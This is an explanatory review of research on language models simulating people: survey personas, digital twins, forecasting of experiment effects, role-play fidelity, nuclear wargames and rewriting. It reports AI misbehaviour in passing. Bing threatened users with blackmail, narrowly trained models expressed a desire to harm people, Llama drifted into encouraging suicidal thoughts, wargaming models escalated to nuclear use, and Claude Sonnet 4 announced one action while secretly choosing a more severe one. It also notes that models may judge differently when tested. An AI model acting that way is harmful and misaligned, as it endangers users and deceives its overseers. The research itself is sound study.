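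Errors in the personas may have added to the compression. Verasight's statistical models estimated party, ideology and past vote separately, which could produce too many Democrats who were conservative or had voted for Trump. A cautious answer would be sensible for such a persona, but real Democrats are more consistent in their party, ideology and vote.

Whether simulated respondents exaggerate or hide group differences also depends on the question. With one answer per persona, exaggeration is most likely when a trait in the description is strongly associated with one answer, as race is with opinions of Trump. If nothing in the description bears on the question, nearly every persona will give the same answer, and a real difference between groups can disappear. That would account for Pew's nearly universal answers. Sharp differences between groups on some questions and almost none on others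 may therefore come from the same fault.

### Predicting one person's answers

Digital twins should predict individuals better than demographic personas do, since they draw on much more information. Peng and colleagues tested this by inviting people who already had twins to take part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, playing each person's twin.

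To measure accuracy, they divided the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. For each question, they also computed the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did the same.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
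|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra information improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas answer 3 for both, and twins answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins rank the two people correctly.

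Ahn and colleagues explain the small gain by splitting every answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate a film 6 out of 10 on average and Ana gives it 9, her deviation is +3. A model that predicts 6 for everyone will often be close, so it can score well on accuracy without using any information about Ana.

Some of Ana's deviation is noise, because she might give the film 8 next month. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and estimated that 61 percent of the variance in deviations was stable. Most of that came from reactions to particular questions, and only about a tenth from a general habit of answering high or low. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent. So people's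 unpredictability isn't the main reason the correlations are low.

In all four of their datasets, the average answer of the other participants predicted individuals' answers slightly better than the model did. A high accuracy score is therefore poor evidence that a twin resembles its person. An earlier study had reported that twins like Peng and colleagues' were 88 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, but in Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that test, the average answer scored 93 percent. The average can't replace a survey, however, because real people must first answer the same question.

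The best results for twins come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys. The researchers then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, after removing overlapping questions. Demographic personas were right 60.4 percent of the time, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3 percent). Twins given both the interview and the survey answers were right 72.8 percent of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

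These twins did more than predict the average. The newer model may have helped, but Peng and colleagues got no better results with Gemini 3 Pro than with GPT-4.1. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues' interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four more in ten. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions were about new situations that the earlier answers barely covered. Ahn and colleagues found a similar difference within one dataset, where the model recovered far more of people's individual views on policies than on other subjects.

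Park and colleagues' twins also did no better than demographic personas at predicting choices in games played for real money. A twin is therefore most useful for questions close to what the person has already discussed, and for those questions, asking the person once and keeping the answer may work nearly as well.

### Five distortions and the loss of variety

Peng and colleagues group the errors they found into five distortions. The twins were too much alike, and they resembled demographic personas more than the people they represented. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their opinions were skewed, for example toward greater trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They were too rational and well informed, and tended to get every factual question right.

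Answers varied less among twins than among people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Simulated people's opinions also fit together too neatly. Park and colleagues measured this through correlations, which are stronger the more a person's answer to one question helps predict their answer to another.

| Measure | Demographic personas | Twins with interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, compared with real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
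| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Many people have views that don't match their politics, such as a conservative who wants higher taxes, and simulations produce too few of them. A campaign using simulations to look for voters it could win over would miss many of them. Adding detailed information about each person removed more than half of the excess on all three measures, but the simulated people still played the money games too rationally.

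Simulated respondents can match the spread of human answers more closely while capturing individuals' views less well. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on people's earlier answers, the typical spread rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, according to Ahn and colleagues' analysis, but the model recovered less than half as much of each person's question-specific views as before. Shuffling people's real answers to a question among their simulated twins would reproduce the human spread exactly, but the twins would be useless for predicting how each person answered.

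### Predicting what an experiment will find

Researchers can use a language model to estimate how much a message changes people's answers. The model answers in the role of many different personas, with and without the message, and the difference between the two average answers is the predicted effect.

In the best-known test, published in *Nature*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments run on representative samples of Americans. The working-paper version, *AI Forecasting* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual effects across 476 treatments. GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters, and its accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so it wasn't just recalling results.

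However, a correlation does not measure the overall size of the effects. If every effect a model predicted were five times too large, the correlation would still be perfect. In five experiments, Park and colleagues found that the effects in their best simulation correlated with the real ones at 0.92 but were typically 4.9 times too large.

A researcher who planned a real experiment around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Part of the inflation comes from the lack of variety in simulated answers, since the usual measure of effect size divides the difference between groups by the spread of answers. On survey questions, the demographic personas' answers had 0.70 times the spread of real respondents' answers. That would inflate effects only about 1.4 times,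 but those personas inflated them 8.2 times.

Models also have more trouble reproducing interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, than main effects. For example, a message might persuade young people but put off older ones. According to *The AI interviewer* (2025), Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions.

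A simulation can look more accurate than it is when it repeats a well-known experiment. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected, and Peng and colleagues' twins showed this default effect strongly in a famous version of the experiment. In a new version, the real participants showed the effect but the twins didn't. The model had probably learned the famous result in training.

Researchers often can't check a simulated effect directly because the real experiment hasn't been run, so they check whether the simulated answers look realistic. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether realistic answers indicate accurate effect estimates. They used an experiment with 11 climate messages and 59,508 people in 62 countries, and had three small models simulate every participant.

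The simulated answers matched people's real answers about as well as predictions from ordinary regressions did. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with 4.4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to the participants' data. Across countries, the accuracy of the simulated answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimated effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

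Adding examples from similar respondents to the prompt produced the most realistic answers in all three models, but it increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people would do, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that took the model through a psychological theory of values and norms reduced that error in eight of nine cases, but a researcher looking only at realism would have had no reason to choose it.

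The models did worst on behaviour. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with climate-friendly action. In one model's simulated data, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. The models seem to predict people's behaviour largely from their beliefs, which overlooks how often people fail to act on what they believe.

Predicting vaccination is a harder test still, because the outcome is something people did outside a survey. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) simulated two field experiments that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. Models that weren't trained on data from the experiments got vaccination rates wrong by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted effects varied erratically in size and direction. Training on a small pilot group corrected the rates but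 not the predicted effects, which reproduced chance differences in the pilot. The resulting forecasts were no better than ones made without a language model.

Models' success with the 70 survey experiments is consistent with their failure with vaccination if they can distinguish strong treatments from weak ones when the outcome is an opinion. The experiments covered many different treatments, so there was plenty of variation to predict. A health agency choosing among similar leaflets needs to detect small differences in behaviour, and the evidence that models can do this is poor.

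### Models trained on human choices

Since post-training for chat seems to cause some of these errors, one possible remedy is to train a model on people's actual responses in experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On experiments excluded from training, their best model's answer distributions were 26 percent closer to the human ones than those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and 13 percent closer than GPT-4o's.

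That improvement was in how answers are distributed and didn't carry over to individuals. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of people's deviations from the average answer each version explained.

| Model | Experiments used in training | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate the responses | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Trained to prefer the real responses | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no such training | 1.5% | 1.8% |

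Both trained versions learned something about individuals in the experiments they trained on, but did no better than an ordinary assistant on new experiments.

Binz and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim for Centaur, the Llama model they trained on data from psychology experiments. They write that such a model can "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) quotes this claim and reports that it has drawn pointed criticism of the methods and a debate about what exactly the model predicts. A model can match people's choices in many experiments by learning the patterns of those experiments and still be unable to simulate people in a new one.

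Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it did worse than GPT. They suggest possible reasons, including the older Llama model it is built on, the prompt format and the unfamiliar tasks. These reasons would be acceptable for a research model, but Centaur is supposed to handle any experiment. Centaur also showed no omission bias in Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas. This is an error in a simulated person, because real people have the bias, though it would be welcome in an adviser.

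## How faithfully can a model play a character?

Researchers can check a simulated survey respondent against real people, but they have to judge a simulated character by how well it fits the book or written description it comes from. Models play kind and competent characters fairly well but do worse with selfish or deceitful ones, and they often mention things the character couldn't know. Yet models cast as national leaders in simulated crises have often threatened nuclear attack.

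### Improvising a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing the character that its prompt introduces. This lets people discuss what the character wants or believes without attributing wants and beliefs to the program. It also helps explain some early failures, such as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot claimed to love one user and threatened others with blackmail in February 2023. Rejected lovers and rogue computers are stock figures in fiction, so when a conversation starts to resemble such a story, the model has many examples to follow.

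A model gives some probability to every character who fits the conversation so far, rather than settling on one in advance. Each reply narrows the range.

One randomly sampled reply can change how a model plays a character for the rest of a conversation, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a prompt introduces only "a ship's doctor", and half of such doctors in the training text are kind and half are bitter. A bitter doctor would give a curt first reply 60 percent of the time, and a kind doctor would 20 percent of the time. If the first reply happens to be curt, the probability that the doctor is bitter rises from 50 to 75 percent.

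Shanahan and colleagues support this view with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have chosen one at the start. Similarly, a detective character whose description doesn't mention family may have a sister in one conversation and be an only child in the next. Having the model write the object down in hidden notes fixes the choice, and an operator can fix a character's details by adding each invented fact to the description.

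### The assistant as one character among many

Shanahan and colleagues focused on base models. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic apply a similar idea to the finished assistant. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training the model on a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that response.

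The best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. This broad change didn't appear when they kept the code the same but had the requests ask for insecure code. Someone who secretly sabotages a program is probably malicious, while someone who supplies bad code on request is only following instructions. If the model were merely copying its examples, we wouldn't expect this difference, because the code was the same both times.

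Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. In versions trained on bad examples, strengthening this pattern increased misbehaviour and weakening it reduced misbehaviour, so the training seems to have drawn on a type of character that the model had already learned.

Some behaviour is harder to explain as a model playing a character. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its notes that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Few people would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to combine two conflicting traits, a habit of answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions and a good knowledge of arithmetic. They may be right, but a theory becomes hard to refute if it attributes human-like behaviour to the character and everything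 else to the model's limitations. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

### Why one part becomes the default

In post-training, nearly all example answers and rewarded responses come from the same helpful speaker, so that speaker becomes the most probable one unless the prompt clearly calls for another.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located this default inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and generated 1,200 responses per role. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the responses that expressed the role. In all three models, the roles differed most along a line with fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. The ordinary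 assistant lay almost at the consultant end. Gemma's base model showed nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the range of characters came from pretraining and that post-training set the assistant's place within it.

The researchers also pushed the models' activity along this line. A model told to be a lawyer typically describes itself as a language model that can help with legal questions. Pushing the activity away from the assistant's end made models more likely to claim to be the character, and pushing harder often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

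Models can also drift away from the assistant character during long conversations, without any interference. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept them close to it, but emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the model's internal activity could move prevented this.

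A model can also drift from a character assigned by a prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. They linked this to the models' attention to the opening instructions, which weakens as the conversation grows. The study does not show that a model that loses its character always returns to being an assistant, but developers do test for that return. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which checks whether models keep to a role, treats it as a violation when a game's villain becomes the players' adviser or guide.

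Both kinds of drift make sense if the model is influenced by the kind of text the recent conversation resembles. Twenty turns of practical questions look like a conversation with an assistant, even if the first line of the prompt describes a pirate. Repeating the description later in the conversation should therefore reduce the drift.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

The default assistant has a strong moral character. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 5.0, Grok 4 and Claude 4.6 described themselves in ways that most resembled heroic and angelic figures from fiction. A role far from that default should be harder to play. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues built the Moral RolePlay benchmark to test this.

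They took characters and scenes from an existing collection and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label each character's traits and place it on one of four moral levels. Villains made up only 2.6 percent of the full set, so the researchers built a balanced test of 800 characters, 200 from each level. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A language model then looked for moments that didn't fit the character and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

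S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the severities, D_m is the highest single severity, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. T raises the score to offset the greater chance of faults in longer performances. A character who speaks eight times and has two faults, of severity 3 and 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 3.4.

| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
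| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

The largest drop in scores, 0.43 points, came between flawed but good characters and egoists. Across models, this drop ranged from 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. Villains scored only slightly lower than egoists, so the main difficulty seems to begin with selfishness rather than malice. Telling the model "you are" the character instead of "you are playing" the character made little difference. In the seven models that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on slightly lowered the average scores for every character type except paragons, whose average did not change.

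Scores fall by 0.59 points in total from paragons to villains. Each extra fault of the mildest grade lowers the score by half a point, so if performances are equally long, a villain has on average little more than one additional mild fault. The decline is consistent, but these models don't refuse villainous parts or play them as saints.

Of the villains' traits, models portrayed hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness worst, with average penalties between 3.52 and 3.55. Cruelty was easier, at 3.33. The reason is visible in a scene where Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6 wrote a wary exchange of hints and provocations and lost 8 points in deductions. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning lost 16, having had the two insult each other until Erawan shoved Maeve. It replaced scheming with anger and made the characters more openly hostile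 than they should have been, so "softening" is a slightly misleading name for the problem.

Yi and colleagues blame models' weaker portrayal of villains on safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. Their figures only partly support this. Loyalty, which no safety training discourages, had a penalty of 3.43 among the moral paragons, a larger penalty than cruelty had among the villains. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 on villains, which fits their explanation because it has strong safety training, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lower. They tested no base models, so they couldn't separate the effect of post-training from the effects of villains being rare in text or of a judge that finds fault with villains more readily.

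*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It also found that morality was the main obstacle, and that the gap between how well models play moral and immoral characters grew substantially during the alignment training that follows supervised fine-tuning. That training lowers the probability of words that an immoral character needs. Raising those probabilities again while the model writes, without retraining it, narrowed the gap significantly. Post-training therefore seems to cause much of the problem, but probably not all of it, because alignment training widened a gap that already existed.

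Newer versions had mostly improved by late 2025. GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 on villains, up from 2.55 for GLM-4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 2.71, up from 2.41 for V3. Grok 4 Fast, at 2.50, was no better than Grok 4. General ability was a poor predictor of villain scores, since GLM-4.6 scored highest but was only tenth in a popular ranking of chatbots. The benchmark has no results for models after 2025, so it is unclear whether the leading assistants of late 2026 still have the gap.

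### Characters who know less than the model

Models find it hard to play an ignorant character because the correct answer is usually also the most probable one. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model that is ignorant by accident because it finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It names France, the 2018 winner, as champion, just as a knowledgeable person in 2018 would. To play the same character, a model that has read about the 2022 final has to give a low probability to a fact that its training made likely.

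*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can play fictional characters at a particular point in their story. A schoolboy in his first year, for example, shouldn't know what happens in his fourth. Across 10,895 test questions, even GPT-4o often gave characters knowledge they shouldn't have had at that point. The digital twins of real people had a similar fault, as they tended to get every factual question right.

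A learner with a misconception is harder to play than one who doesn't know the material. A pupil who believes that longer decimals are larger will say that 0.35 is more than 0.4, because 35 is more than 4, but will correctly say that 0.62 is more than 0.4. A faithful simulation has to get the first comparison wrong and the second right every time. A model told to play a weak pupil might answer both correctly, or make scattered mistakes that no single misconception would produce. A trainee teacher practising on that simulated pupil would have no misconception to diagnose, even if the pupil's total score were realistic.

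Historical characters raise the same problem on a larger scale. Small cues can make a model answer as if it were living in another period. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. But a model that sounds Victorian can still use later knowledge, because that knowledge remains in its weights.

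Training a model only on text from before a chosen date addresses the cause of anachronisms, since the model can't repeat an event that none of its text mentions. Later knowledge can still get in through wrongly dated books, modern introductions to old editions, and post-training examples written today by people or models. The right cut-off date also doesn't guarantee an accurate character. A model trained on every book printed by 1850 would draw on far more knowledge than a farm labourer of that year had, and it would mostly repeat the opinions of people who published.

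Asking a model to play an expert can't add knowledge that the model lacks, though it might bring out knowledge that a plain question doesn't. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles with four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement over using no role. One possible reason is that the assistant is already close to the consultants and analysts in Lu and colleagues' map of roles, so telling it to be one changes little.

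Giving a model a role can still change its judgements, as it did when models played an HR expert estimating salaries or a journalist labelling Bangla comments. A persona is therefore worth testing as a way to change tone or a known bias, but there is little reason to expect it to make the model's facts more accurate.

### Leaders in simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made wargames a common test of language models. In each run, one model played eight invented nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and send messages. The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times in three scenarios, one of which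 began with no conflict.

All the models escalated at first, and none showed significant de-escalation over a whole simulation. Of the four post-trained models, GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose them in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of actions. GPT-4's base model chose them in about 7 percent, and one reason it gave was simply "We have it! Let's use it." Post-training seems to have made GPT-4 less likely to take nuclear actions, though the base model may have launched some of its strikes because it understood the instructions poorly.

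Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer two-player games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, six between each pair of models and one with each model playing itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more extreme one, and told only the side whose choice it had replaced.

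In the table, tactical weapons are those for use on the battlefield, and a strategic war is a full nuclear exchange. The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, which include both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Made nuclear signals | Used tactical weapons | Made strategic threats | Reached strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
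| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme, while Gemini chose it once. No model ever picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Threats also worked poorly, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

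GPT-5.2 played very differently when it faced a deadline. It used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Only certain scenarios had time limits, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower figures. The Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI announced it that December. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, recommended actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the country and, in the crisis scenarios, added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

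In crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. When asked whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, every model answered no at least 99 percent of the time.

Part of the contrast with Payne's results arises because his games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, gave models many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16). That is still much less than Payne's 64 to 86 percent, so the game itself must also raise the rate. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios have no opponent who hits back, no score and no deadline.

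The models' answers also varied from run to run. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On about a quarter of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### Where the escalation comes from

Language models play schemers badly and prefer inaction when they advise people on moral dilemmas, but the same kinds of model readily escalate conflicts when they play heads of state. Researchers have offered three main explanations for the escalation, which can all be partly true: the models' training text, the wording of the scenario and the rules of the game.

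Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. If so, a model playing a leader in a crisis would continue the kind of text in which crises get worse. Models also respond to what they have learned to associate with a country's name. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than prejudice. A quarter of the explanations the researchers examined for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

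But gloomy text doesn't seem to be the whole cause. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models that assessed a real conflict as it unfolded didn't default to apocalyptic predictions. They were forecasting rather than commanding, which suggests that the task affects how models use what they learned.

Wording also has a clear effect. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models playing out a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. In some prompts, Payne told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and described one of the leaders as unpredictable. A model that played such a leader cautiously would be unfaithful to the part. In the December benchmark, though, the extra sentences about survival and nuclear strikes significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for only three of the eight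 models, by at most 8 points.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tried to isolate the effect of the rules. AI players controlled two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after the researchers gave one side, Red, new tactical weapons. When the researchers instead gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

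In that experiment, the objective seems to be the cause. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and the models' choices vary so much between runs that chance could explain some of the difference. They also can't say why their first two versions were so much calmer than Payne's games, which differed both in having set goals and in offering a menu of moves. A larger experiment could vary these two features separately and run base models alongside their post-trained versions to measure what each stage of training contributes.

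The objective may also explain why models seem mild when they play villains but warlike when they play presidents. Training rewards an assistant for completing the task it is given. A model playing a president who must win a territory has such a task, and it is allowed to use force. GPT-5.2 used responsible language even for one of its nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled" and limited to military targets. A model playing a villain has no goal to complete in the scene, and the judge grades how subtly it portrays malice.

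The same contrast appears with deceit. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but 60 to 70 percent of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. The game made deception easy because the model only had to announce one option and choose another. Playing the manipulative Maeve is harder, because a model has to write dialogue that lets the reader, but not the other character, see the deceit. Post-training may suppress that kind of dialogue without preventing a deceptive choice from a menu, but no experiment has yet compared the two directly.

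### Testing models and predicting people

Wargames help researchers find out how a model behaves under pressure. GPT-5.2 would have looked safely restrained to anyone who tested it only in open-ended games. The games are also easy to repeat, so researchers can change the deadline or the objective and see the effect. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends running each question several times, shuffling the options and varying the country, because an average from one setting can mislead. It adds that passing such tests wouldn't show that a model is ready to inform real decisions.

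Models may answer differently when they are being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. A fixed list of options can also distort their answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of their answers to crisis questions, usually proposing a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve.

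Predicting what human leaders would do is a different aim, and the evidence that models can do it is weak. Payne argues that simulation could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. His own games have no human players for comparison, and neither does the December benchmark. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to act more cautiously than the models in their study did, and they cite no case of real leaders behaving like the models. Payne's models used nuclear weapons in almost every game, though no state has used them in war since 1945.

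Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that human players bring grudges, forgetfulness and a concern for survival, and that professional games exist more to study how people reach decisions than to see who wins. A prompt could describe a grudge or hide some of the earlier moves, so a model could imitate some of these differences. But someone would have to check that the imitation was accurate, and too few leaders have faced a real nuclear crisis to provide a good sample. Human wargames are an imperfect check too, because, as League and Dawson point out, games push people towards action more than reality does. Even a model that matched those players perfectly might not behave as people would in a war.

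## What changes when a model rewrites someone's prose?

It is easier to check the fidelity of a rewrite than of a played character, because we can compare the rewrite with the writer's own text. Models usually keep the subject and the main facts, but they make the prose more formal and less personal, even when the user asks only for small corrections. They sometimes also change how strongly the writer makes a claim or which side the writer takes. Rewriting also makes texts by different people more alike.

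### A letter to the landlord

Suppose a tenant asks a model to improve this sentence:

"I can't sleep because the guy upstairs drops weights at 2 most nights, and I think he knows."

A typical rewrite would be:

"Persistent late-night noise from the upstairs apartment is disrupting my sleep, and the resident is clearly aware of it."

| Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|
| can't sleep | disrupting my sleep | The contraction goes, and the problem sounds milder |
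| "I" twice | "my" once | The writer is less present |
| because | no connecting word | The cause becomes the subject of the sentence |
| the guy upstairs | the upstairs apartment, the resident | Informal words become formal |
| drops weights | noise | The source of the noise disappears |
| at 2 most nights | persistent late-night | The hour and the frequency become vague |
| I think he knows | is clearly aware | A guess becomes a statement of fact |

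The changes to the contraction, the pronouns and the formality of the wording are matters of style. Dropping the weights and the hour changes the meaning. So does stating the guess as fact, which could embarrass the tenant if the neighbour denies it. Another loss is visible only when several letters are compared. If a second tenant's "The gentleman above me exercises at an ungodly hour" also becomes "persistent late-night noise", the landlord can no longer tell the two writers apart.

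### Measuring style, meaning and variety

Researchers measure style by counting things such as contractions, pronouns, commas and long words before and after a rewrite. To compare whole vocabularies, they can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of each word in the two versions, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when every word has the same share in both versions and 1 when the versions have no words in common. Word order doesn't affect it, so "the benefits outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits" have a divergence of 0.

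The usual measure of whether a rewrite keeps the meaning is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two versions. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), this mainly reflects the topic and gives too little weight to negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

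A high embedding similarity between a text and its rewrite can't rule out a small edit that reverses a claim, and a lower one may reflect only new wording. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful restatement may change nearly all of them. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. The reversals moved the embedding less than the restatements did in all 180 comparisons. In a design that controlled for overlap, the reversals moved it more in 29 of 36, so embeddings do respond to negation.

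Changes in the strength of a claim are smaller still. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes an edit from "roughly 1.5 percent" water to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit makes a true claim false. Someone has to compare the claims one by one to catch this. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that polishing seldom changed the meaning of scientific claims, but disagreed about which claims had changed.

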